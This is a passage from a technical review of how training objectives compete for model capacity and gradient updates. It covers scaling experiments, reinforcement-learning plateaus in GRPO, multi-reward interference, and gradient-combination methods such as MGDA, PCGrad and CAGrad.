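The same team then added two artificial tasks to the pretraining data of OLMo, an open family of language models. They trained models of five sizes, from 4 million to 4 billion parameters, on up to 210 billion tokens. Both tasks use 100 random tokens, each with a hidden value from 0 to 99. In the comparison task, the model is given two of these tokens and must predict a label that depends on whether the first has the lower value. In modular addition, it must predict the token whose value is the sum of the two values, minus 100 if the sum is 100 or more. The training data contained only half of the 10,000 possible pairs, so a model could do well on the other half only if it had learned the hidden values.

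Task frequency ranged from about 1,000 examples per batch to one example every ten batches. Larger models learned the rarer tasks much better, and on modular addition only the larger models with frequent examples generalized to new pairs. On the comparison task, with 10 to 100 examples per batch, models of every size had about the same task loss at a given general language modelling loss, so size only made learning faster. With only one example per batch, the smaller models fell behind one after another, and their task losses levelled off at different values while their general loss kept improving.

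The spacing of examples also affected task loss. Each run received $n$ examples every $n$ batches, with $n$ between 1 and 100, so the total number of examples was the same in every run. The runs with the widest gaps had the highest task loss.

The gradient measurements are harder to interpret. Huang and colleagues took the neurons with the largest gradients on the comparison task and measured the cosine between each batch's gradient and the task's gradient over all 10,000 pairs. In batches that contained the task, the cosine averaged 0.08 in the 1-billion-parameter model and 0.04 in the 300-million-parameter model. In the 20-million-parameter model, the cosine varied widely from batch to batch, and most of it came from the unrelated text, which had the average cosine of 0.10 mentioned earlier.

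They call this interference, but a positive cosine means that training on the unrelated text was, to first order, lowering the task's loss. The wide swings are better evidence of disturbance than the average, though large cosines are also more likely to occur by chance in a small model. The loss curves give more direct support, because they show that the larger models kept more of the improvement after each group of injected examples.

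Huang and colleagues present their account as a partial explanation of scaling, alongside limits on what a model can represent and differences in how efficiently models use data. They note that they did not test larger models or overtrained ones. They also chose frequencies close to those of tasks that OLMo already learns from ordinary text. In the language models, they varied only frequency, because the complexity of a natural task is hard to define.

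### Facts, languages and overlapping features

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, found that a model may not learn a set of facts until their share of the training data passes a sharp threshold. They mixed web text with invented biographies that gave each person's birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. A 70-million-parameter model recalled almost nothing about 320,000 people when the biographies made up 25% or less of the data. Recall began to climb once they passed 30%. At 20%, training for 16 times as long barely helped, even though the model saw each biography about 3,000 times.

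Their explanation resembles the frequency-times-strength ranking, with bits of storage in place of features. The model uses each additional bit where it lowers the total loss most, and if the biographies are rare enough, storing web text always lowers it more. The theory predicts that the minimum frequency at which a model learns a fact falls as a power of model size. In their experiments the exponent was about 1.15, so a model ten times as large can learn facts about 14 times as rare.

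A model can therefore learn more facts from less data. A 410-million-parameter model recalled almost none of 1.28 million biographies. When Gu and colleagues discarded half of them, each remaining person appeared twice as often, and recall rose to 37%. When they kept 62.5%, recall was still nearly zero. If a dataset is small but important, repeating fewer items may take much less compute than training a bigger model.

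Competition is milder between tasks that have a lot in common, such as modelling different languages. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, trained models of up to 8 billion parameters and fitted the loss on each language as

$$L = L_\infty + A\,\frac{K^{0.11}}{N^{\alpha}} + B\,\frac{K^{-0.04}}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $K$ is the number of languages, $N$ is now the number of parameters, and $D$ is the number of training tokens per language. The positive exponent on $K$ means that more languages need more capacity. The negative one means that each language needs slightly less data of its own, because it benefits from the others. By this fit, quadrupling the number of languages without reducing performance on any of them takes 1.4 times the parameters and 2.74 times the total data. This requires about 3.8 times the training compute, slightly less than training four separate models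 of the original size, but produces a single model only 1.4 times as large.

Language models can also represent more than $N$ features at width $N$ by storing them in overlapping directions. This is called superposition, and it works best when few features are active at once. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, found strong superposition in four families of open models. In their toy model, the squared overlap between directions and the loss both fall in inverse proportion to the width. A rare feature in such a model may be present but subject to interference from other features, and doubling the width halves that interference.

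In the language models examined, loss falls with width at nearly the predicted rate, with an exponent of 0.91. But the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cautions that these measurements treat tokens as features and cover only the output layer, so they do not identify what limits the rest of the network. Nobody can yet calculate a language model's critical width from its number of dimensions.

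### The Bell boundary

A test borrowed from physics tries to detect when a shared representation runs out of room. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *The Bell Boundary of Shared Representations*, take two tasks $a_1,a_2$ from one family and two tasks $b_1,b_2$ from another, and train a separate network on each of the four pairs $(a_i,b_j)$. They score an answer $+1$ if it is right and $-1$ if it is wrong. $E_{ij}$ is the average product of the two scores, and the statistic is

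$$S = E_{11}+E_{12}+E_{21}-E_{22}$$

If a task's answers do not depend on which partner it trained with, then the four scores $A_1,A_2,B_1,B_2$ are fixed on any input, and they contribute $A_1(B_1+B_2)+A_2(B_1-B_2)$ to the sum. One bracket is always 0 and the other is 2 or $-2$, so $S$ cannot exceed 2. Bell's theorem uses the same argument to show which correlations between particles no shared hidden cause can explain, although the networks involve no quantum effects.

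The main experiment used networks with four binary inputs and one hidden layer. Tasks $a_1$ and $b_1$ each require copying an input. Tasks $a_2$ and $b_2$ each require computing whether two inputs differ (the XOR function), which takes more hidden units. The table gives averages over 100 random starts.

| Hidden width | $E_{11}$ | $E_{12}$ | $E_{21}$ | $E_{22}$ | $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.06 | −0.02 |
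| 2 | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.22 | 1.74 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.53 | 2.31 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 2.04 |
| 7 to 20 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

Networks with three hidden units got about 95% of the answers right on an XOR task when trained on it alongside a copying task, but only about 87% when trained on it alongside the other XOR task, because the two hard tasks competed for the same units.

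The paper reports the same rise and fall in larger networks. In one test, image networks were given two handwritten digits and had to either answer an easy yes-or-no question about each digit or classify it into one of ten classes. $S$ peaked at 2.96, in a network where each ten-way task reached about 99% accuracy when paired with an easy task but only 62% to 65% when paired with the other ten-way task. The excess disappeared in wider and deeper networks.

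For language models, Wu and colleagues varied the rank of LoRA adapters, which are small trainable matrices added to a frozen model. The rank controls how many parameters can adapt. On four different language tasks, BERT, an older text encoder, peaked at 2.22 at rank 2 and returned to about 2 at rank 16. When the four tasks were the same paraphrase test in four languages, BERT never exceeded 2. Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, peaked at 2.05 on mathematics, reading and logic.

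An $S$ above 2 supports a narrower conclusion than the paper draws. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that one network with four heads can never exceed 2, because its four answers to each input all come from the same representation. They exceed 2 only by combining separately trained networks. The excess therefore shows that a task's solution depended on its partner, but not that no shared solution exists, because training may have missed one. At width 4, 53% of the runs fitted their tasks almost perfectly, so that width is enough for every pair, but the average $S$ was 2.04 because the other runs fell short.

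A value at or below 2 is even less informative. Random guessing gives about 0 and perfect performance gives exactly 2, so the value returns to 2 at large widths mostly because the networks had solved every task.

In the language tests, ordinary accuracies would have been as informative as $E_{ij}$. The experimenters randomly paired examples from different datasets, so each $E_{ij}$ is on average the product of the two tasks' mean scores. For BERT at rank 2, this product was 0.65 when mathematics was paired with an easy task and 0.95 when commonsense questions were. If partners made no difference, the two hard tasks together would have given at least 0.62, but they gave 0.37. This is good evidence that tasks compete for capacity in a small adapter. However, the scores for the digits, this mix of BERT tasks and Qwen all come from training examples, so the evidence is about fitting the training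 data.

Results from the small networks add to the doubts about gradient conflict as a warning sign. The average cosine between the two tasks' gradients was most negative at width 3, about $-0.81$, but it was still negative in wider networks that solved every task.

### What extra size does not fix

A large model has spare capacity only if its training data have not already used it up. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, pretrained small models of 6 million parameters and then taught them more Spanish, with a penalty for changing their predictions on text the models had generated. A model that had seen 20 tokens per parameter improved in Spanish without getting worse in English. One that had seen 17,000 tokens per parameter could improve in one language only by getting worse in the other. Companies often train small models on very large amounts of text to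 make them cheap to run, and these models may have little room left for a new objective. In further experiments, larger models forgot less at the same pretraining loss, but rehearsing earlier text reduced forgetting by much more than size did.

Greater width also does not reliably reduce forgetting when a network learns tasks one after another. *On the Theory of Continual Learning with Gradient Descent for Neural Networks* (2025) cites conflicting earlier results, including experiments in which more width always reduced forgetting and an analysis in which the benefit shrinks as networks grow. Graldi, Breccia and colleagues (2025), in *The Importance of Being Lazy*, trace much of the disagreement to how far a network's features change during training. In their account, width helped in experiments where the features changed little, but the benefit vanished in a study with longer training, which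 makes the features change more. They also compared two schemes for scaling the outputs and learning rates of wider networks. Under one common scheme, a wider network's features change less during training, and forgetting fell. Under the other, µP, the features keep changing at any width, and extra width did not reduce forgetting on a sequence of image tasks. Width therefore protected old tasks only where it also made the network learn fewer new features. When the same images were available all at once, wider networks that learned more features did better.

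Increasing model size also does not remove gradient imbalance. The large differences in gradient size between reinforcement learning tasks, described earlier, appeared in models with billions of parameters. Even if a bigger model has room for every task, one task may still account for most of each update.

When two objectives reward different answers to the same prompt, adding features cannot satisfy both. For example, if one reward is higher for a full answer to a dangerous request and another is higher for a refusal, no response can maximize both, however well the model represents the request. Most prompts don't involve this conflict, and on those, more capacity can help keep helpfulness and harmlessness separate. However, training does not guarantee the separation, and the two can still rely on some of the same neurons.

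## Plateaus when reinforcement learning has several objectives

A model with enough capacity for every objective can still take a long time to learn some of them. In supervised learning, the training data contain the right answers, but in reinforcement learning the model has to produce a good answer before training can reinforce it, so it learns little from objectives on which it does badly. *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) showed that if the objectives also interfere with one another, the model may learn them one at a time, with a plateau before each. The argument is mostly theoretical and rests on a problem small enough to solve exactly.

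### Two contexts and a shared bias

Suppose a model faces one of two contexts and picks one of two actions. Action 1 earns a reward of 1 in context 1, action 2 earns 1 in context 2, and the other choices earn nothing. Let $J_1$ and $J_2$ be the probabilities of picking the right action in each context. Each context has its own parameter, and the two share a bias $\theta_3$ toward action 1:

$$J_1 = \sigma(\theta_1+\theta_3), \qquad J_2 = \sigma(\theta_2-\theta_3)$$

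Here $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ turns any number into a probability. Raising the bias helps in context 1 and hurts in context 2. The gradients are

$$\nabla J_1 = J_1(1-J_1)\,(1,0,1), \qquad \nabla J_2 = J_2(1-J_2)\,(0,1,-1)$$

and the cosine between them is $-1/2$ everywhere, so a single shared number is enough to create a constant gradient conflict.

Now let training climb $J_1+J_2$ in very small steps, with time $t$ equal to the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. Writing $g_k$ for $J_k(1-J_k)$, we get

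$$\frac{dJ_1}{dt} = g_1(2g_1-g_2), \qquad \frac{dJ_2}{dt} = g_2(2g_2-g_1)$$

Context 1 gains $2g_1^2$ from its own gradient and loses $g_1g_2$ through the bias, so its performance falls when $g_2$ is more than twice $g_1$. When both probabilities are small, this happens if $J_1$ is less than half of $J_2$. Schaul and colleagues call such a region winner-take-all, since only one objective improves there. If starting points near the origin are spread evenly over all directions, 59% of them fall in the two winner-take-all regions.

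For example, if $J_1$ starts at 5% and $J_2$ at 20%, integrating the equations numerically shows $J_1$ dropping below 1% while $J_2$ climbs to about 98%. $J_1$ starts to recover only after that. At the slowest point, the total improves a few hundred times more slowly than at the start, because the path has come close to $(0,1)$, where $g_1$ and $g_2$ are both zero and learning stops. The same is true at $(1,0)$. Both are saddle points, so a path that passes nearby eventually leaves for the optimum at $(1,1)$.

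### Why supervised learning has no plateau here

A supervised learner sees the right action for each context and raises $\log J_1+\log J_2$. The gradient of $\log J_1$ is $(1-J_1)(1,0,1)$, and the cosine between the two gradients is still $-1/2$. But the factor $J_1$ has gone, so the signal is now strongest when performance is zero. The first equation becomes

$$\frac{dJ_1}{dt} = J_1(1-J_1)(1-2J_1+J_2)$$

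In the supervised version, $J_1$ falls only if it is above $(1+J_2)/2$. Interference therefore holds back the context that is ahead, whereas in reinforcement learning it holds back the one that is behind. Schaul and colleagues prove that the supervised version has no saddle points and that its progress never slows and then picks up again, so it has no plateaus.

The equations also give how long context 1 takes to reach 50% once the model has fully learned context 2. Starting from 1%, this time is about 2.8 with supervised learning and 54 with reinforcement learning. Starting from 0.1%, it is about 4 with supervised learning and 506 with reinforcement learning. Lowering the starting value tenfold therefore makes the reinforcement learning plateau almost ten times as long.

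In simulations that started at a tenth of the maximum performance, 20% of the on-policy runs (those that learned only from the model's own current choices) went through a plateau where progress was $10^{-5}$ or less. Even progress of about $10^{-4}$ makes the whole run ten times as long as one that improves both contexts evenly. The plateaus largely disappeared when the contexts shared no parameters. They also disappeared when the model learned from uniformly random actions, which include the right one no matter how badly the model performs. Making the network wider or deeper did not change these results.

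With eight contexts and eight actions, a typical run first learned roughly three contexts, then the others one by one. Each plateau lasted exponentially longer than the one before. One explanation is that performance on the last context gets worse throughout the earlier stages, so learning it starts from a much lower level than at initialization. Another is that each step toward learning a new context worsens performance on those already learned, and correcting this undoes part of the step.

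The argument extends to any objective whose gradient has the form $f(J)\,v$, where $f$ depends only on current performance $J$. If $f(0)=0$, there are saddle points. If the gradients also conflict, one-winner regions lead toward those points. Whether large networks behave this way has to be tested experimentally, and Schaul and colleagues note that many complex reinforcement learning problems show no visible plateaus.

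### Vanishing signals in GRPO

In GRPO, if the answers sampled for a prompt all fail or all succeed, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update. This is common. *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model found a correct answer within 32 attempts for fewer than half the problems in a mathematics training set.

Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, as standard GRPO does, strengthens the signal from prompts that almost always fail. If the reward is 0 or 1 and the probability of success is $p$, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) shows that the GRPO gradient is then the ordinary gradient $\nabla p$ divided by this standard deviation. Equivalently, according to *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), GRPO performs gradient ascent on $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ instead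 of $p$. Both results are for very large groups, but *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) finds that GRPO with finite groups also performs gradient ascent on a function that increases with $p$.

Combining these formulas with the bandit is our own inference, not a published result. In the bandit, $\nabla p = p(1-p)\,v$, so the division leaves

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}\,v = \sqrt{p(1-p)}\;v$$

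Near zero, $\sqrt p$ is much larger than $p$, but it still goes to zero as $p$ does, so the saddle points remain. Context 1 now gets worse only if $g_2$ is more than four times $g_1$, which shrinks the one-winner regions from 59% to 31% of starts near the origin. Once the model has learned context 2, context 1 takes about 10 units of time instead of 54 to get from 1% to 50%, and 32 instead of 506 to get there from 0.1%.

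Real groups do worse than this on the hardest prompts. If $p$ is far below $1/n$, a group of $n$ answers usually contains no success, and the expected signal is about $p\sqrt{n-1}$. For groups of 16, that is 3.9 times the signal without the division, but it is again proportional to $p$. A prompt with a tenth of the success rate therefore stays on its plateau about ten times as long, just as it would without the division.

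The gradient is also zero at $p=1$, so a mastered prompt cannot counteract updates for other prompts until some of its answers start to fail. In *ReSI-Math* (2026), retraining a model on one problem raised its successes on that problem from 11 to 16 out of 16, but its successes on a related family of problems it had already mastered fell from 64 to 23 out of 64.

### Evidence from language models

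Qu and colleagues offer the most direct evidence that easy problems can hold back hard ones. They collected 256 hard problems on which the Qwen model had failed in all 128 attempts, and trained it on these alone or together with easier ones. Their version of GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. They also tried adding guidance, by including the opening of a human-written solution in some copies of each hard problem. The table gives the average success rate per attempt on the hard problems, as a percentage. It was 0.57% before training.

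| Training problems | Without guidance | With guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 256 hard | 13.55 | 15.50 |
| 256 hard, 256 easy | 8.22 | 14.32 |
| 256 hard, about 1,000 easy | 2.24 | 13.98 |

Dilution could explain some of the decline in the middle column, because hard problems make up only a fifth of the largest mixture. It can't be the main obstacle, though, since the guided runs contained the same easy problems and lost little. Guidance gives the model some successes to learn from, which it needs according to the theory. The share of hard problems solved at least once in 32 attempts is further evidence against dilution as the main obstacle, since it levelled off early in the mixed run but kept rising when the model trained on hard problems alone.

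Increasing the number of easy problems from 256 to about 1,000 cut the success rate per attempt to roughly a quarter. But the share of hard problems solved at least once in 16 attempts rose slightly, from 23.8% to 25.1%, which fits less well with the preceding explanation. The model still found solutions but did not learn to repeat them.

In a smaller experiment, the model trained on one hard problem and one easy problem. It learned the hard problem much more slowly alongside an unrelated easy problem than alone. For a closely related easy problem, Qu and colleagues report a slight speed-up in the text but a slowdown in the plot's caption, so the direction of the effect is unclear. They attribute the pattern to ray interference based on these learning curves, but did not measure whether the two problems' gradients conflict.

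*The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (Nguyen, La and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern across larger sets of mathematics problems. On the Minerva benchmark, GRPO raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy from 11.6% to 29.4%, but the share of problems it could solve at least once in 256 attempts fell from 66.9% to 60.7%. Performance worsened mostly on problems where the original model had given correct answers a low probability. During training, the model also became less likely to produce correct solutions that it had found before, and the drop over 256 attempts suggests that it often didn't replace them with other correct ones.

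The proposed remedy trains the model only on problems where its most likely answer is wrong, and adds a penalty for forgetting its original answers. On Minerva, the model reached 30.4% accuracy, and 71.7% over 256 attempts. Because the method makes both changes at once, it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from leaving out the easy problems.

### Several rewards for one answer

When one answer earns several rewards, a hard prompt can produce a strong update unrelated to the objective the model is failing at. Suppose correctness has a weight of 1 and brevity a weight of 0.1. If all the sampled answers are wrong and half are short, the short answers get a total reward of 0.1 and the rest get 0. GRPO subtracts the mean of 0.05 and divides by the standard deviation of 0.05, so the advantages are $1$ and $-1$. They would be just as large if half the answers had been correct and all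 equally long. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore cancels the small weight on brevity when the answers don't differ in correctness and so give the model no signal about it.

Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, studied how individual rewards change during reinforcement learning with several objectives. They used nine models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and compared nine ways of combining objectives, five that work on the rewards and four that work on the gradients. For mathematics tasks, they rewarded accuracy, clarity and conciseness. Other tasks covered programming, instruction following, summarization and safety.

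A run counted as showing interference if one objective fell clearly from its peak while another kept improving. On one mathematics benchmark, this happened in 19 of 30 runs, 18 of them on two small Qwen2.5 models, and accuracy was always the objective that fell. When GRPO replaced the simpler algorithm used in those runs, it happened in 21 of 30. One of the small models reached a final accuracy of 53.5% when trained on accuracy alone, but 35.9% when trained on all three rewards. The cosines between the objectives' gradients were mostly positive or near zero, so gradient conflict again did not predict the interference.

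The design of the conciseness reward probably explains much of the damage. An answer earned the reward if it was shorter than the average of all answers so far in training, so the target kept falling as answers shrank. Average length fell to 113 tokens, compared with 505 when accuracy was the only reward. In the summarization task, summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about four and lost most of their content. A fixed length limit might have done far less harm.

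### When a reward rises

Lu and Jiang derive a simple condition for a reward to improve. Let $s$ be the combined score of an answer and $r_m$ one of the rewards. An idealized update multiplies the probability of each answer by $e^{\eta s}$ and rescales so that the probabilities add to one. To first order in $\eta$, the average of $r_m$ then changes by

$$\Delta r_m \approx \eta\;\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Cov}(r_m, s)\big]$$

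where the covariance is taken over the model's answers to a prompt $x$ and then averaged over prompts. A reward rises if the answers that earn it also tend to have high total scores.

Suppose accuracy, clarity and conciseness each count for a third of the total reward. The model's correct answers are long and muddled and score 1/3, while its wrong answers are short and clear and score 2/3. If 20% of the answers are correct, the covariance between accuracy and the total reward is $0.2\times0.8\times(1/3-2/3)$, or about $-0.05$, so the next update makes the model less accurate. This can't happen with only two equally weighted rewards of 0 or 1, because a correct answer always scores at least as much as a wrong one.

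The absolute value of the covariance is at most the product of the standard deviations of $r_m$ and $s$. A reward that every answer earns, or that none earns, has a standard deviation of zero, so its covariance is zero and it does not change. This is another form of the vanishing signal in the bandit.

The condition predicted some declines but missed the main one. Accuracy in the mathematics task fell from 0.50 to 0.36 even though its covariance was almost never negative on the training prompts. Lu and Jiang explain that the condition describes a single update, not a whole run. A deeper reason may be that the idealized update changes the answers to each prompt separately, so it leaves out the effect of shared parameters, which causes all the interference in the bandit.

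The safety task measured harmlessness with a classifier for toxic language. The score was 0.999 both before and after training, so it had almost no room to improve, and the classifier would not flag a polite answer to a dangerous request. The experiment therefore provides almost no evidence about how safety and other objectives interfere.

### Raising the weight of a neglected reward

Lu and Jiang's proposed remedy, COVER, tracks a running average of the covariance between each reward and the advantage used in the update. If this average falls below a target, COVER raises the reward's weight, but it never lowers an individual weight. With the highest accuracy target tested, final accuracy rose from 35.8% to 43.5%, while the conciseness score fell from 0.96 to 0.86.

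At that setting, the covariance never reached the target, so COVER raised the weight on accuracy at every step until it made up 74% of the total. A fixed higher weight might have done as well. At a target of 0.15, which the covariance sometimes reached, COVER did no better than equal weights. COVER also failed to fix the summaries, and on a 7-billion-parameter model only one of four targets reliably helped. In the safety task, it raised the weight on harmlessness at every step, from 0.33 to 2.25, because the covariance is near zero both when the model has mastered an objective and when it can't learn it.

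The paper also offers a convergence proof, based on the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition. If $V$ is the expected total score and $V^*$ its best value, the condition is

$$\tfrac12\|\nabla V\|^2 \ge \mu\,(V^*-V)$$

for some positive $\mu$, which rules out a flat gradient far from the optimum. The proof assumes that scores are bounded, that no token's probability gets too close to 0 or 1, and that the gradients from the separate tokens of a good answer reinforce one another. Lu and Jiang acknowledge that this last assumption is strong, and checking it in a modern language model would be far too expensive.

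Even with these assumptions, the formula for $\mu$ gives a positive value only if the model already assigns enough probability to the best complete answer. For a prompt the model almost never solves, $\mu$ is negative and the theorem gives no guarantee, so it rules out plateaus only where the model already does fairly well. The theorem also concerns the total score, which can converge while one of the rewards falls.

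### Keeping rewards or policies separate

Some newer methods compute advantages without first adding up the rewards. GDPO standardizes each reward within the group before adding the results, so a reward with a small numerical range still has influence. Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ORPG*, go further and compute a separate gradient for each reward. If two gradients agree, ORPG partly evens out their sizes. If they conflict, it removes the conflicting components or, when one objective has priority, only those of the less important objective.

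On three sets of helpfulness and safety prompts, ORPG raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's average usefulness score to 5.59 and its harmlessness score to 6.90. The best scores among GRPO, GDPO and a third method were 5.17 and 6.46. In mathematics, ORPG reached 66.7% accuracy, against 60.7% for GRPO, but its answers were about 60% longer. ORPG also compared lengths only among correct answers, which by itself protects accuracy from the pressure to be brief, so its handling of gradients may explain less of the mathematics result than it seems to.

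*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes PRISM, which trains a separate policy for each reward and one more that represents failures of any kind. To choose each token, PRISM adds the scores from the reward policies and subtracts those from the failure policy. Users can change the weights on these scores after training. When the number of rewards in a tool-use task increased from one to three, PRISM's correctness stayed nearly the same, while GDPO's fell.

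The policies are only partly separate because, to save memory, they share one network and differ only in their learned prefixes. Every reward policy updates the shared parameters, so interference is still possible. Generating each token also takes one pass through the network per policy, though these can run in parallel. On science questions, the largest improvement came mainly from following the required answer format. For another model, the reported gain of eight points depends on an average that doesn't match the figures in its row. Recalculating the average reduces the gain to about 2.6 points.

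Treating rewards separately can stop one from drowning out another, but it cannot create a signal for a reward that no sampled answer earns, because that reward's advantages are all zero. The model first needs some successes to learn from. Qu and colleagues used partial solutions to provide these.

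## Algorithms that adjust conflicting gradients, compared with a weighted sum

Some training algorithms compute a separate gradient for each objective and, instead of simply adding the gradients, combine them in a way meant to help every objective at each step. The best known are MGDA, PCGrad and CAGrad. They take more time and memory than a weighted sum, and since 2022 researchers have disagreed about whether they achieve anything that well-chosen fixed weights can't.

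### One pair of gradients, four ways to combine them

Suppose two tasks have gradients $g_1=(1,0)$ and $g_2=(-1,1)$ on two shared parameters. Their inner product is $-1$, so they conflict. A small step $-\eta d$ lowers the loss of task $i$ by about $\eta\langle g_i,d\rangle$, so $\langle g_i,d\rangle$ is the task's rate of improvement. The average gradient, $(0,\,0.5)$, improves task 2 at a rate of 0.5 but does not improve task 1.

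MGDA, the multiple-gradient descent algorithm, dates from 2012, and Sener and Koltun adapted it to deep networks. It steps along the shortest vector that a weighted average of the gradients can produce:

$$d=\sum_i\lambda_i g_i,\qquad \lambda=\arg\min_{\lambda_i\ge 0,\ \sum_i\lambda_i=1}\Big\|\sum_i\lambda_i g_i\Big\|^2$$

With weights $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$, the average is $(2\lambda-1,\,1-\lambda)$. Its length is smallest at $\lambda=0.6$, which gives $d=(0.2,\,0.4)$. Both tasks then improve at a rate of 0.2. The rates are equal because the shortest vector is perpendicular to the line joining the two gradients. MGDA gives short gradients large weights, so if $g_2$ were ten times as long, task 1 would get 95% of the weight.

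PCGrad, which Yu and colleagues proposed, compares the gradients in pairs. If two of them conflict, it removes from each the component that opposes the other:

$$g_i \leftarrow g_i-\frac{\langle g_i,g_j\rangle}{\|g_j\|^2}\,g_j$$

This turns $g_1$ into $(0.5,\,0.5)$ and $g_2$ into $(0,\,1)$. Their sum is $(0.5,\,1.5)$, and the rates of improvement are 0.5 and 1. A plain sum would have given 0 and 1, so to first order task 1 gains and task 2 loses nothing. (Some safety methods project only one of the two gradients.)

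PCGrad doesn't change gradients that don't conflict, even if one is much larger than the other. *Do Understanding and Generation Fight?* (2026) points this out for a model that both interprets and produces images. The gradients of the model's two objectives are nearly orthogonal, so using PCGrad is almost the same as adding them, and the larger gradient still dominates.

CAGrad comes from Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning*. It starts from the average gradient $g_0$ and searches nearby for the direction that most helps the task that improves least:

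$$\max_d\ \min_i\ \langle g_i,d\rangle\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|d-g_0\|\le c\,\|g_0\|$$

With $c=0.5$, CAGrad searches a disc of radius 0.25 around $(0,\,0.5)$. Task 1 improves least there, at a rate equal to the first coordinate of $d$, so the best choice is the disc's rightmost point, $(0.25,\,0.5)$, where both tasks improve at a rate of 0.25. With $c=0.2$, the direction is $(0.1,\,0.5)$, and tasks 1 and 2 improve at rates of 0.1 and 0.4. At $c=0$ CAGrad is ordinary gradient descent, and as $c$ grows very large its direction approaches MGDA's.

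| Rule | Direction | Rate for task 1 | Rate for task 2 | Task 1's share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | (0, 0.5) | 0 | 0.5 | 50% |
| MGDA | (0.2, 0.4) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 60% |
| PCGrad, summed | (0.5, 1.5) | 0.5 | 1 | 57% |
| CAGrad, $c=0.5$ | (0.25, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 60% |

The last column is possible because each of these directions is a weighted sum of the two gradients. *MAdam* (2026) describes the three algorithms in general as weighted sums whose weights change at every step. In this example, fixed weights of 0.6 and 0.4 would give the same direction as MGDA and CAGrad. The algorithms can therefore behave very differently from a fixed weighting only if their weights change a lot during training.

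With three or more tasks, PCGrad makes its projections one after another, and a later projection can bring back a conflict that an earlier one removed. *A Unified Framework for Gradient Aggregation in Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) describes a case where the final direction opposes one of the original gradients, and notes that PCGrad's original guarantees cover only two objectives.

### Where each algorithm stops

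Moving along MGDA's direction $d$ lowers every task's loss at a rate of at least $\|d\|^2$. If the losses are smooth and bounded below, small enough steps therefore lower all of them until $d$ shrinks to zero, which is the definition of Pareto stationarity.

The stationary point MGDA reaches depends on where training starts. In the toy model with both heads fixed at 1, if $w$ starts at 2, MGDA follows task A's gradient, which is the shorter one, and approaches $w=1$, where task A has a loss of 0 and task B a loss of 4. If $w$ starts at $-2$, task B's loss approaches 0 and task A's approaches 4.

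PCGrad stops at yet another point. With steps of $\eta=0.1$ on the summed gradients, it moves from 2 to 1.2 and then to 0.72. The gradients now point in opposite directions, so projection reduces each one to zero, and training ends with losses of 0.08 and 2.96. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for two tasks, PCGrad stops wherever the gradients are exactly opposed. These endpoints are Pareto optimal, but the starting point and the step size determine the trade-off.

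Exact opposition must be rare in a network with millions of parameters. A more practical weakness of MGDA is that it stops as soon as any one task's gradient is zero, since it can then give that task all the weight. This probably explains a result from Jiang and colleagues, whose MGDA models drew every grid correctly but answered only 39% of the questions. By the end, the gradient for drawing was 0.4% as long as the gradient for answering, so MGDA would give nearly all the weight to drawing, which the model had already learned. The usual implementation counteracts this by first rescaling each gradient by its length and loss.

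CAGrad has a different guarantee. Let $D$ be the gap between the average loss at the start and its lowest possible value. If $c$ is below 1 and the step size $\alpha$ is small enough, the squared lengths of the average loss's gradient, added up over all the steps, come to at most

$$\frac{2D}{\alpha\,(1-c^2)}$$

This total stays finite however long training runs, so the gradient must go to zero. In the toy model with fixed heads, CAGrad ends at $w=0$ with a loss of 1 on each task, the same point where gradient descent on the average loss ends. The bound is looser than the one for ordinary gradient descent, by a factor of 1.33 at $c=0.5$ and 5.3 at $c=0.9$.

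So the theorem gives no reason to expect a better trade-off from CAGrad than from equal weights. Any advantage has to come from the path CAGrad takes during optimization. Liu and colleagues tested this on a two-parameter problem with a steep valley in which one task's gradient dominates. Gradient descent with Adam got stuck from two of five starting points, while CAGrad, MGDA and PCGrad reached the Pareto front from all five. None of the proofs rules out convergence to a bad stationary point, such as the toy model's all-zero setting.

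### Why noisy gradients break the proofs

These guarantees assume exact gradients, but training estimates each gradient from a small batch. Suppose a model has one parameter, task 1's gradient estimate is always 1, and task 2's is 3 or $-1$ with equal chance. Both true gradients are 1, so the correct MGDA direction is also 1.

Suppose two tasks both have a true gradient of 1. Every batch gives 1 for task 1, but gives 3 or $-1$ for task 2 with equal probability. An algorithm that chooses the shortest weighted average of the two gradients puts all the weight on task 1 when task 2's gradient is 3, so the direction is 1. When task 2's gradient is $-1$, the algorithm weights the tasks equally and the gradients cancel. The expected direction is therefore 0.5, half of what it should be. Because the weights and the gradients come from the same batch, task 2 gets weight only when its gradient has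 the wrong sign. Taking more steps doesn't average this bias away. A sum with fixed equal weights is unbiased, since it gives 2 or 0, with a mean of 1.

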